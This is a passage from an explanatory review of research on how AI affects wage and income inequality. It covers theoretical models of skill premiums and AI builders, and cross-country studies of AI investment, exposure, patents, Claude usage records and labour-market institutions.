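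Hosseini and Lichtinger also left out displacement, because its effect on inequality ranges from a large increase to a decrease depending on numbers that are hard to measure. Entry takes time in reality, so in a second model they gave each pair of occupations its own retraining time and let AI cut the average from 1.15 to 0.89 years. Easier entry alone narrows the 90/10 gap by 9.6%, from 122.8 to 111.0 log points. Half of the fall in a related measure, the variance of log wages, comes within five years and 80% within nine. If productivity gains affect pay before new entrants do, inequality could rise for some years even if it later falls.

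### Robots and AI in 52 countries

Ribeiro and Prettner (2025), in *The Skill Premium Across Countries*, simulate the effects of robots and AI on the skill premium in 52 countries, using data from 2019. In their model, robots can replace less-skilled workers and AI can replace skilled ones. Employers combine less-skilled workers and robots into one kind of input and skilled workers and AI into another. If everything else stays the same, the ratio of skilled to less-skilled pay is proportional to

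H^(γ − φ)

where H is the amount of skilled work that people and AI do together, φ measures how easily AI replaces skilled workers, and γ measures how easily the two kinds of input replace each other. More AI always raises H. It therefore lowers the skill premium if φ is greater than γ, and raises it if φ is smaller.

In these models, AI competes with skilled workers but also makes their kind of work cheaper, so customers want more of it. The competition matters more if AI is a close substitute for skilled workers, and the extra demand matters more if it is a poor one.

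Ribeiro and Prettner set φ at 0.5 and γ at a third, which correspond to elasticities of substitution of 2 and 1.5. With these values, a 10-log-point increase in skilled work lowers the skill premium by 1.7 log points. If φ were 0.2, the same increase would raise the premium by 1.3 log points. In their model, if every country had as much AI investment per worker as the United States, the ratio of skilled to less-skilled pay would fall by 28% on average. If every country had as many robots per worker as South Korea, the ratio would rise by 187%.

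The direction of the AI result depends on the value of φ, which they chose to fit the theory and did not estimate. With other values, between 0.1 and 0.3, they found that a tenfold increase in AI raises the premium, by at most 4.4% in the countries where the effect is largest.

The sizes of these effects are also hard to believe. By the model's formula, a fall of 28% means that if a country invests as much in AI as America did in 2019, people and AI together do about seven times as much skilled work as before. The model reproduces each country's output but not its actual skill premium. In the model's starting values, skilled workers earn a third less than less-skilled ones in Iceland and more than four times as much in Japan.

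### AI as a product of labour

The wage distribution includes the people who build AI. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model three kinds of worker. Substitutable workers, such as translators and routine programmers, do work that AI can do equally well, though they can also help to produce AI. AI builders, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to produce AI and also work in the rest of the economy. Other workers, such as nurses and shop staff, neither build AI nor compete with it.

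No employer pays a substitutable worker more than AI costs for the same work, so their wage equals the price of AI and falls as AI becomes more productive. AI companies compete with other employers for builders, which raises builders' pay faster than total output. Other workers' pay rises in line with output. While AI is replacing substitutable workers, the ratio of builders' pay (wC) to substitutable workers' pay (wS) is

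wC/wS = (A · Φ)^(1/α)

where A is the productivity of AI production, α is the share of AI's production costs that goes to builders, and Φ is a constant that depends on α. The numbers Jackson and Kanik use to illustrate their model give each group a third of all pay before AI and divide the cost of AI production equally between builders and substitutable workers. Applying their equations to these numbers gives the following wages, with pay before AI set at 100.

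| Productivity of AI production | Substitutable workers | AI builders | Other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (firms start using AI) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3.0 | 65 | 146 | 105 |
| 3.5 (AI has replaced all substitutable workers outside AI production) | 55 | 165 | 110 |
| 6.0 | 66 | 198 | 132 |

Wage gaps grow until AI has replaced substitutable workers everywhere outside AI production and they all help to produce AI. After that, everyone's pay rises by the same proportion. In this example, substitutable workers earn as much as they did before AI only when productivity reaches about 21, roughly ten times the level at which firms started using AI. If substitutable workers can't work in AI production, the gap between them and the builders grows without limit.

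Training more people as builders doesn't narrow the pay gap between builders and substitutable workers during the transition, whereas it would in the race between education and technology. More builders would make AI cheaper, and the pay of both groups would fall by the same proportion. Retraining still helps those who move into better-paid work. A monopoly over AI would slow the growth of wage gaps, because a monopolist charges more and sells less, but some of the income would go to its owners as profit.

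Jackson and Kanik prove that pay gaps between these groups grow, but that doesn't determine what happens to the 90/10 ratio, because they classify people by the work they do, not by what they earn. In the example, the percentage changes in pay by the end of the transition are the same however many workers each group has, so the groups can start on different wages.

| | Substitutable workers | AI builders | Other workers | Highest ÷ lowest |
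|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutable workers in the middle, before | $40 | $60 | $20 | 3.0 |
| Substitutable workers in the middle, after | $22 | $99 | $22 | 4.5 |
| Substitutable workers at the bottom, before | $20 | $60 | $40 | 3.0 |
| Substitutable workers at the bottom, after | $11 | $99 | $44 | 9.0 |

If AI replaces translators who earn $40, they end up earning no more than shop staff, so wage gaps narrow in the lower half of the distribution, while the top moves further ahead of the rest. If it replaces call-centre workers who earn $20, inequality widens throughout the distribution. AI builders are a small part of the workforce, and much of their gain could be above the 90th percentile, which the 90/10 ratio doesn't capture. Jackson and Kanik did not calibrate the model to data, so the sizes of these effects are only illustrative.

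### The assumptions that decide the sign

| Model | Effect of AI | Assumption that produces it | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockall and colleagues | Wage inequality falls | AI takes over mostly well-paid people's tasks | Stronger complementarity with high earners |
| Althoff and Reichardt | Wage inequality falls | AI lowers the skills that tasks require | No simplification |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Inequality between occupations rises | Productivity gains are larger in expert jobs, and customers switch easily between occupations | A lower elasticity of substitution, or small productivity gains |
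| Ribeiro and Prettner | Skill premium falls | AI replaces skilled workers more easily than the two kinds of work replace each other | A value of φ below γ |
| Jackson and Kanik | Pay gaps between groups grow | AI competes directly with some workers and needs others to build it | For overall inequality, high starting pay among the workers AI replaces |

In three of these models, AI substitutes for some group of workers, and its effect on inequality depends mainly on how much that group earns and whether anyone gains from working alongside AI. In Hampole and colleagues' study of American firms, highly paid occupations slightly increased their share of employment despite high exposure to AI, so a model in which no one gains from working alongside AI probably exaggerates how much it narrows inequality.

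The evidence for simplification is better, since most experiments find that AI helps weaker workers more on the same task. But Althoff and Reichardt, like Hosseini and Lichtinger, rely on language models to judge how much AI lowers the skill each task requires. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that these ratings are hard to validate. If language models overestimate how far AI can replace human skill, both economic models overstate the equalising effect, and the agreement between their ratings wouldn't reveal the error.

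None of the five models includes unemployment. In a model where everyone works, when employers stop hiring young people in exposed occupations, those young people take other jobs and lower the pay there. If some of them stay out of work instead, measured wage inequality could fall through the composition effect alone.

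## Comparisons between countries

Models of the labour market give different predictions about AI mainly because economists have to assume how workers, employers and customers will respond. Countries differ in how much AI they use, how many graduates they have and how they set pay, so comparing them could replace some of these assumptions with evidence. Most comparisons so far use data from before ChatGPT, and few measure wages.

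AI can change inequality within countries and between them, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a rich country has one worker earning $20 an hour and another earning $60, and a poor country has one earning $2 and another earning $10. AI raises the rich country's wages to $26 and $66 and doesn't reach the poor country. Inequality within the rich country narrows, because the better-paid worker now earns 2.5 times as much as the other instead of three times as much. But the rich country's average wage rises from 6.7 to 7.7 times the poor country's. Headlines often don't distinguish between the two kinds of inequality. For example, the Jakarta Post's *AI 'widening economic inequality', IMF boss warns* (2026) reports a warning about nations that the AI boom could leave behind.

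### AI investment and household income

Cornelli, Frost and Mishra (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, services globalisation and income inequality*, compared 86 countries between 2010 and 2019. For each country and year, they calculated total private investment in AI per person over the previous five years, including share offerings and takeovers. They then regressed measures of income on this figure, with constants for each country and year, so the results come from changes within countries. The table shows how household incomes differ when AI investment is one standard deviation ($13.67 a head) higher.

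| Households | Average income | Difference in income | Average share of all income | Difference in share, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest tenth | $7,457 | +$54 (not significant) | 2.34% | −0.04 |
| Fifth tenth, just below the middle | $21,915 | +$365 | 7.28% | −0.02 |
| Richest tenth | $75,624 | +$1,312 | 29.05% | +0.10 |

The gain is much larger in dollars at the top than near the middle, but both gains are about 1.7% of each group's average income. Income shares are better evidence of whether inequality is rising, and they changed little. The Gini coefficient would rise from 37.5 to about 37.8 on a scale of 0 to 100.

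These figures measure household incomes, not wages, so they also reflect profits and how many people work. Where AI investment was one standard deviation higher, labour's share of national income was roughly 0.3 percentage points lower, so some of the gain at the top may have been profit. The share of the population in work was also about 0.3 points lower, and job losses can reduce the incomes of poor households without changing anyone's wage.

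Cornelli and colleagues also found relatively fewer middle-skill jobs and more high-skill ones, which they consider consistent with skill-biased change. But their middle-skill group doesn't correspond to the middle of the wage distribution, because it includes shop assistants and farmers, while craft workers and machine operators count as low-skilled.

The study can't show that AI caused these changes, and Cornelli and colleagues don't claim that it did. They find that each extra dollar of AI investment per head is associated with about $96 more GDP per head, which is far too much to be the return on the investment. More likely, investors put money into AI where the economy was already growing fast, or a boom in technology and finance attracted investment and raised top incomes at the same time. Country constants can't remove such influences, because they account only for differences between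 countries that stay the same over time. Investment also differs from use. If a Spanish bank buys American software, AI use rises in Spain, but the investment may all be in America.

The estimates are also probably less precise than they appear. The investment figures are five-year totals, so a country's figures for 2017 and 2018 have four years in common. The method for calculating the margin of error nevertheless treats the ten years as independent.

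### Pay in exposed occupations before ChatGPT

Georgieff (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and wage inequality*, used a version of the Felten index to compare wages in 36 occupations across 19 OECD countries between 2014 and 2018. Pay gaps between occupations narrowed in those years. Real pay rose by 11.6% for assemblers and 9.5% for personal service workers, but only 5% for business professionals and 2.7% for chief executives.

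AI does not appear to be the main cause of the narrowing. Business professionals are highly exposed to AI, but Georgieff found no relationship between an occupation's exposure and its pay growth. The OECD's *What impact has AI had on wage inequality?*, a summary of the research, attributes the narrowing largely to minimum wages, which governments raised to protect low-paid workers from inflation.

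Inequality within occupations also fell, and it fell more in those more exposed to AI, such as managers, lawyers and engineers. Occupations that were one standard deviation more exposed, about the gap between managers and sales workers, had 1.5 percentage points lower growth in the 90/10 ratio. That is the difference between a ratio that stays at 4 and one that falls to 3.94. Minimum wages are unlikely to explain this, because they mostly raise pay in low-paid occupations, which tend to be less exposed.

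AI may have helped weaker workers catch up, as it did in later experiments with support agents and writers. But the OECD also mentions a possible composition effect, in which weaker workers leave an occupation because they can't adapt to AI. Pay gaps between men and women, and between younger and older workers, did not narrow more in the exposed occupations than in others.

Albanesi and colleagues studied employment and pay in 16 European countries between 2011 and 2019. They grouped workers by sector and detailed occupation, and measured AI exposure with both the Felten index and Webb's patent index. An increase of 25 percentiles in exposure was associated with a 4.3% increase in a group's share of employment on the Felten index (for example, from 1% to about 1.04% of all jobs) and a 2.6% increase on Webb's. Occupations with highly skilled workers accounted for the increase. Exposure was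 only weakly related to relative wages.

Employment can rise without relative pay rising if the supply of workers keeps up with demand, and European universities may have produced enough graduates to fill the new jobs. Pay agreements may also have slowed the response of wages, or exposure may have had little to do with AI use in those years.

*The relationship between Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure and return to education* (2024), a working paper from the Institute for Structural Research in Warsaw, uses the European Union's 2018 earnings survey. It finds that workers in jobs more exposed to AI earn more, and that this advantage is much larger for highly skilled workers than for others. Among the highly skilled, the advantage is larger in Eastern Europe than in the West, which the paper links to differences in labour costs.

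If AI caused these differences, it would be raising the return to education. But the survey compares workers at a single point in time, so it has the same weakness as the Italian and Indian studies. It also doesn't contradict Georgieff's result, which concerns changes in pay.

These data all predate generative AI. The latest are from 2019, when relatively few employers used AI of any kind. The studies are therefore weak evidence about the effects of chatbots, though researchers often cite them alongside newer work.

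### Patents and workers' share of income

Minniti, Prettner and Venturini published *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* in 2025, but their data cover 2000 to 2017. They measured AI by patents in 273 regions. The labour share, the part of a region's income that goes to employees, averaged 52% and was lower where the stock of AI patents per worker had grown more.

Minniti and colleagues report that doubling AI patents reduces the labour share by 0.5 to 1.6%, but their coefficients, −0.005 and −0.016, are elasticities, so doubling implies a fall of about 0.3 to 1.1%. They calculate that AI reduced the labour share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points over the whole period. This would increase income inequality slightly, but it doesn't show what happened to inequality among wage earners.

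For 2010 to 2017, they also estimated the effect on workers with different levels of education. A group's share of regional income is its share of employment times its average pay, divided by output per worker. Since the regressions hold output per worker constant, subtracting the effect on a group's employment share from the effect on its income share gives a rough estimate of the effect on its pay. This table shows the results for a doubling of AI patents.

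| Education | Share of regional income | Share of employment | Implied average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (some tertiary education) | −2.1% | −0.1% (not significant) | −2.0% |
| Medium (finished secondary school) | −2.3% | +0.1% (not significant) | −2.3% |
| Low (less than that) | −1.4% | +0.8% | −2.2% |

Estimates by Minniti and colleagues imply that AI patents were associated with lower pay relative to output. The fall was almost the same for all three education groups, so the pay gaps between them stayed about the same. Minniti and colleagues conclude that AI harms medium- and high-skilled workers most, which is true of shares of income. The least educated group's share fell less because more of its members had jobs.

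The regional pay figures are also partly estimated. Minniti and colleagues had data on pay by education only for whole countries and industries, so they approximated each region's wages from its mix of industries and workers. If AI lowered graduates' pay in Munich but not in the rest of Germany, their data could easily miss it. Patents pose a further problem because they show where the applicant is, but other regions may use the invention.

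Minniti, Prettner and Venturini's next paper, *AI innovation and labor market polarization* (2026), reports that AI reduced the ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled workers' total pay by nearly 7%, mainly in countries that specialise in AI. About half of the reduction came from relative wages and half from employment, so the pay gap would have narrowed by roughly 3.5%. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 estimates, which imply almost no change in relative pay. So far, the European patent evidence gives some support to the idea that AI competes with skilled workers, but it doesn't settle whether this has narrowed wage gaps.

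### Who saves time with AI

Records from 2025 and 2026 do cover generative AI. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, uses five samples of about a million Claude conversations each, the last from February 2026. The records include Anthropic's estimates of the time AI saves on each task. For example, modifying software would take a person about 3.5 hours alone and 18 minutes with AI, while answering a customer's questions would take 21 minutes alone and about three with AI.

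Fan and Nguyen valued the saved hours at each country's wages and scaled them up to include other chatbots. The total for 86 countries was $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of their GDP. Other assumptions about the size of the market give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. These figures measure the value of the time saved, not extra pay. An hour saved counts three times as much for someone earning $60 an hour as for someone earning $20.

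They also measured how far AI's gains tilt towards well-paid occupations, using a concentration index that works like a Gini coefficient but ranks occupations by pay. The index is 0 if the gains are in proportion to employment and close to 1 if they all go to a few people in the best-paid occupations. It was positive in nearly every country, including the United States (0.49) and Tanzania (0.98).

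Part of this difference comes from the mix of jobs in each country. If all the gains go to the best-paid occupations, the index equals 1 minus those occupations' share of employment. It would be 0.97 in a country where 3% of workers have such jobs and 0.70 in one where 30% do, even though only professionals use AI in both. So a higher index in a poor country doesn't mean that its professionals gain more from AI than those elsewhere.

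The tilt is weakening in many countries. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 between November and February. Use had begun to spread from software into education, sales and office work. But the records cover only Claude's consumer website, whose users included unusually many programmers, so a change in who uses Claude could look like a change in AI use generally.

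As with exposure, a strong tilt towards high earners doesn't show that wage inequality will rise, and Fan and Nguyen leave open whether workers or firms receive the gains.

The newest cross-country surveys are about jobs. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published in December 2026, found no widespread displacement in 14 countries. Few firms said AI had played a major role in cutting staff, but the risk of losing a job appeared larger for early-career and low-skilled workers and for people at large employers. Job losses among low-paid workers can lower measured wage inequality while raising household income inequality, so a comparison between countries that used only one of these measures would be incomplete.

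### Minimum wages, bargaining and informal work

The same technology can affect pay differently in countries with different labour market institutions, such as minimum wages. In the three-worker economy, a $15 machine took over the bookkeeper's work, the bookkeeper moved into cleaning, and the cleaning wage fell from $20 to $16.40. Suppose the law now forbids paying anyone less than $20 an hour.

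| | Cleaning wage | Hours of cleaning work for the former bookkeeper | High-skilled wage | Highest ÷ lowest wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum wage | $16.4 | 1 | $82.0 | 5.0 |
| Minimum wage of $20 | $20.0 | 0.52 | $75.8 | 3.8 |

With a minimum wage of $20 an hour, employers want only about 1.5 hours of cleaning for every two that the workers offer. If the original cleaner keeps a full hour, the former bookkeeper gets about half an hour and earns $10.30 instead of $16.40. The minimum makes hourly wages more equal but leaves the former bookkeeper with less income. If employers can hire cleaners informally, outside labour law, the wage falls back towards $16.40.

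Bargaining also affects who gets the gains. In Albanesi and colleagues' theoretical model, a union and an employers' federation negotiate pay in each occupation, and the wage is

W = κ · (O/L + δ + γ)

where κ is the union's bargaining power, O/L is output per worker, δ is what workers would receive without an agreement, and γ is what failing to agree would cost employers. If AI raises output per worker by $10 an hour, the wage rises by $5 where κ is 0.5 and by $3 where it is 0.3. AI could then widen or narrow the gap between two occupations that it helps equally, depending on which has the stronger union.

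Researchers have not tested these explanations well. The OECD's point about minimum wages explains why pay gaps narrowed between 2014 and 2018, but it doesn't show whether a minimum wage changes the effect of AI. Albanesi and colleagues found that the relationship between exposure to AI and employment varied across Europe. The differences seemed to be related to education, the speed at which technology spreads, competition rules and laws restricting dismissal. It is hard to separate these four influences with only 16 countries, and the comparison covers employment rather than pay.

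Most other cross-country regressions do not adjust for how wages are set. Cornelli and colleagues adjust for education, bank credit, trade, government spending and foreign investment, but not for unions or minimum wages. Minniti and colleagues found a higher labour share in regions with more manufacturing and suggest that strong unions may be the reason, but they did not measure unions directly. Their result for AI patents held when they adjusted for the quality of government, business start-ups, motorways and broadband, none of which measures wage-setting.

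Institutions could also be one reason why Ribeiro and Prettner's 52-country simulation doesn't reproduce countries' actual skill premiums.

Informal work matters most in poorer countries, where many people have no legal contract. Cornelli and colleagues' sample includes 50 emerging and developing economies, but their regressions don't include a measure of informality. The Colombian study can't fill this gap, because it uses formal employment as part of its proxy for AI adoption.

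Evidence from within countries is more direct, but mixed. Among British AI users, consultation or bargaining over pay was associated with more equal pay, but in Denmark chatbots had no larger effect where pay is flexible. A better test would follow similar workers, in occupations that use AI to different degrees, before and after a change in the minimum wage or in the coverage of union agreements. Comparing Denmark with the United States can't replace this test, because the countries also differ in education, taxes, industries and much else.

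### Gaps between countries

The evidence that AI could widen gaps between countries is more consistent, though it is mostly about exposure, use and growth. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) estimates exposure in 108 countries with about 89% of the world's workers, using surveys of what people do at work in 53 countries and predictions for the rest. Workers in low-income countries were about 0.8 standard deviations less exposed than those in high-income countries, with the standard deviation measured among American workers.

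Differences in tasks within the same occupation explained about 78% of the variation in AI exposure between countries, and the mix of occupations explained 22%. For example, an office worker who keeps paper records is less exposed than one who uses spreadsheets and email. The use of digital technology accounted for 24 to 45% of the variation, more than education and skills. Studies within poorer countries may also measure exposure inaccurately, since those in India and Colombia used scores based on American jobs.

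*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025) compares the growth of 16 industries in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023. Industries more exposed to AI grew faster in countries with better digital infrastructure, skills and regulation. The researchers estimate from this that generative AI's short-run effect on growth is about a third smaller in emerging economies than in advanced ones. They had no data on AI use, and growth in a single year soon after the pandemic could reflect many other differences between countries.

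People in richer countries also use AI more. Anthropic (2025) found that use of Claude was 4.6 times the level expected from population in Singapore and 2.9 times in Canada. Users in countries with little AI use were more likely to hand over whole tasks, even after Anthropic adjusted for the kinds of tasks.

AI can also affect countries that hardly use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automating services may become cheaper than buying them from abroad, which would close off one way for poorer countries to grow. Call-centre jobs can pay well by local standards, so losing them would also change inequality within those countries.

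AI can also affect a country through the earnings of its migrants abroad. Murugan (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimates that Tajikistan's own exposure to AI is below average, but money sent home from Russia equals 37% of its GDP. Counting Russia's exposure as well puts Tajikistan above average. This assumes that migrants have the same kinds of jobs as other workers in Russia. If most of them work on building sites, the adjusted figure overstates how much AI could affect the money they send home.
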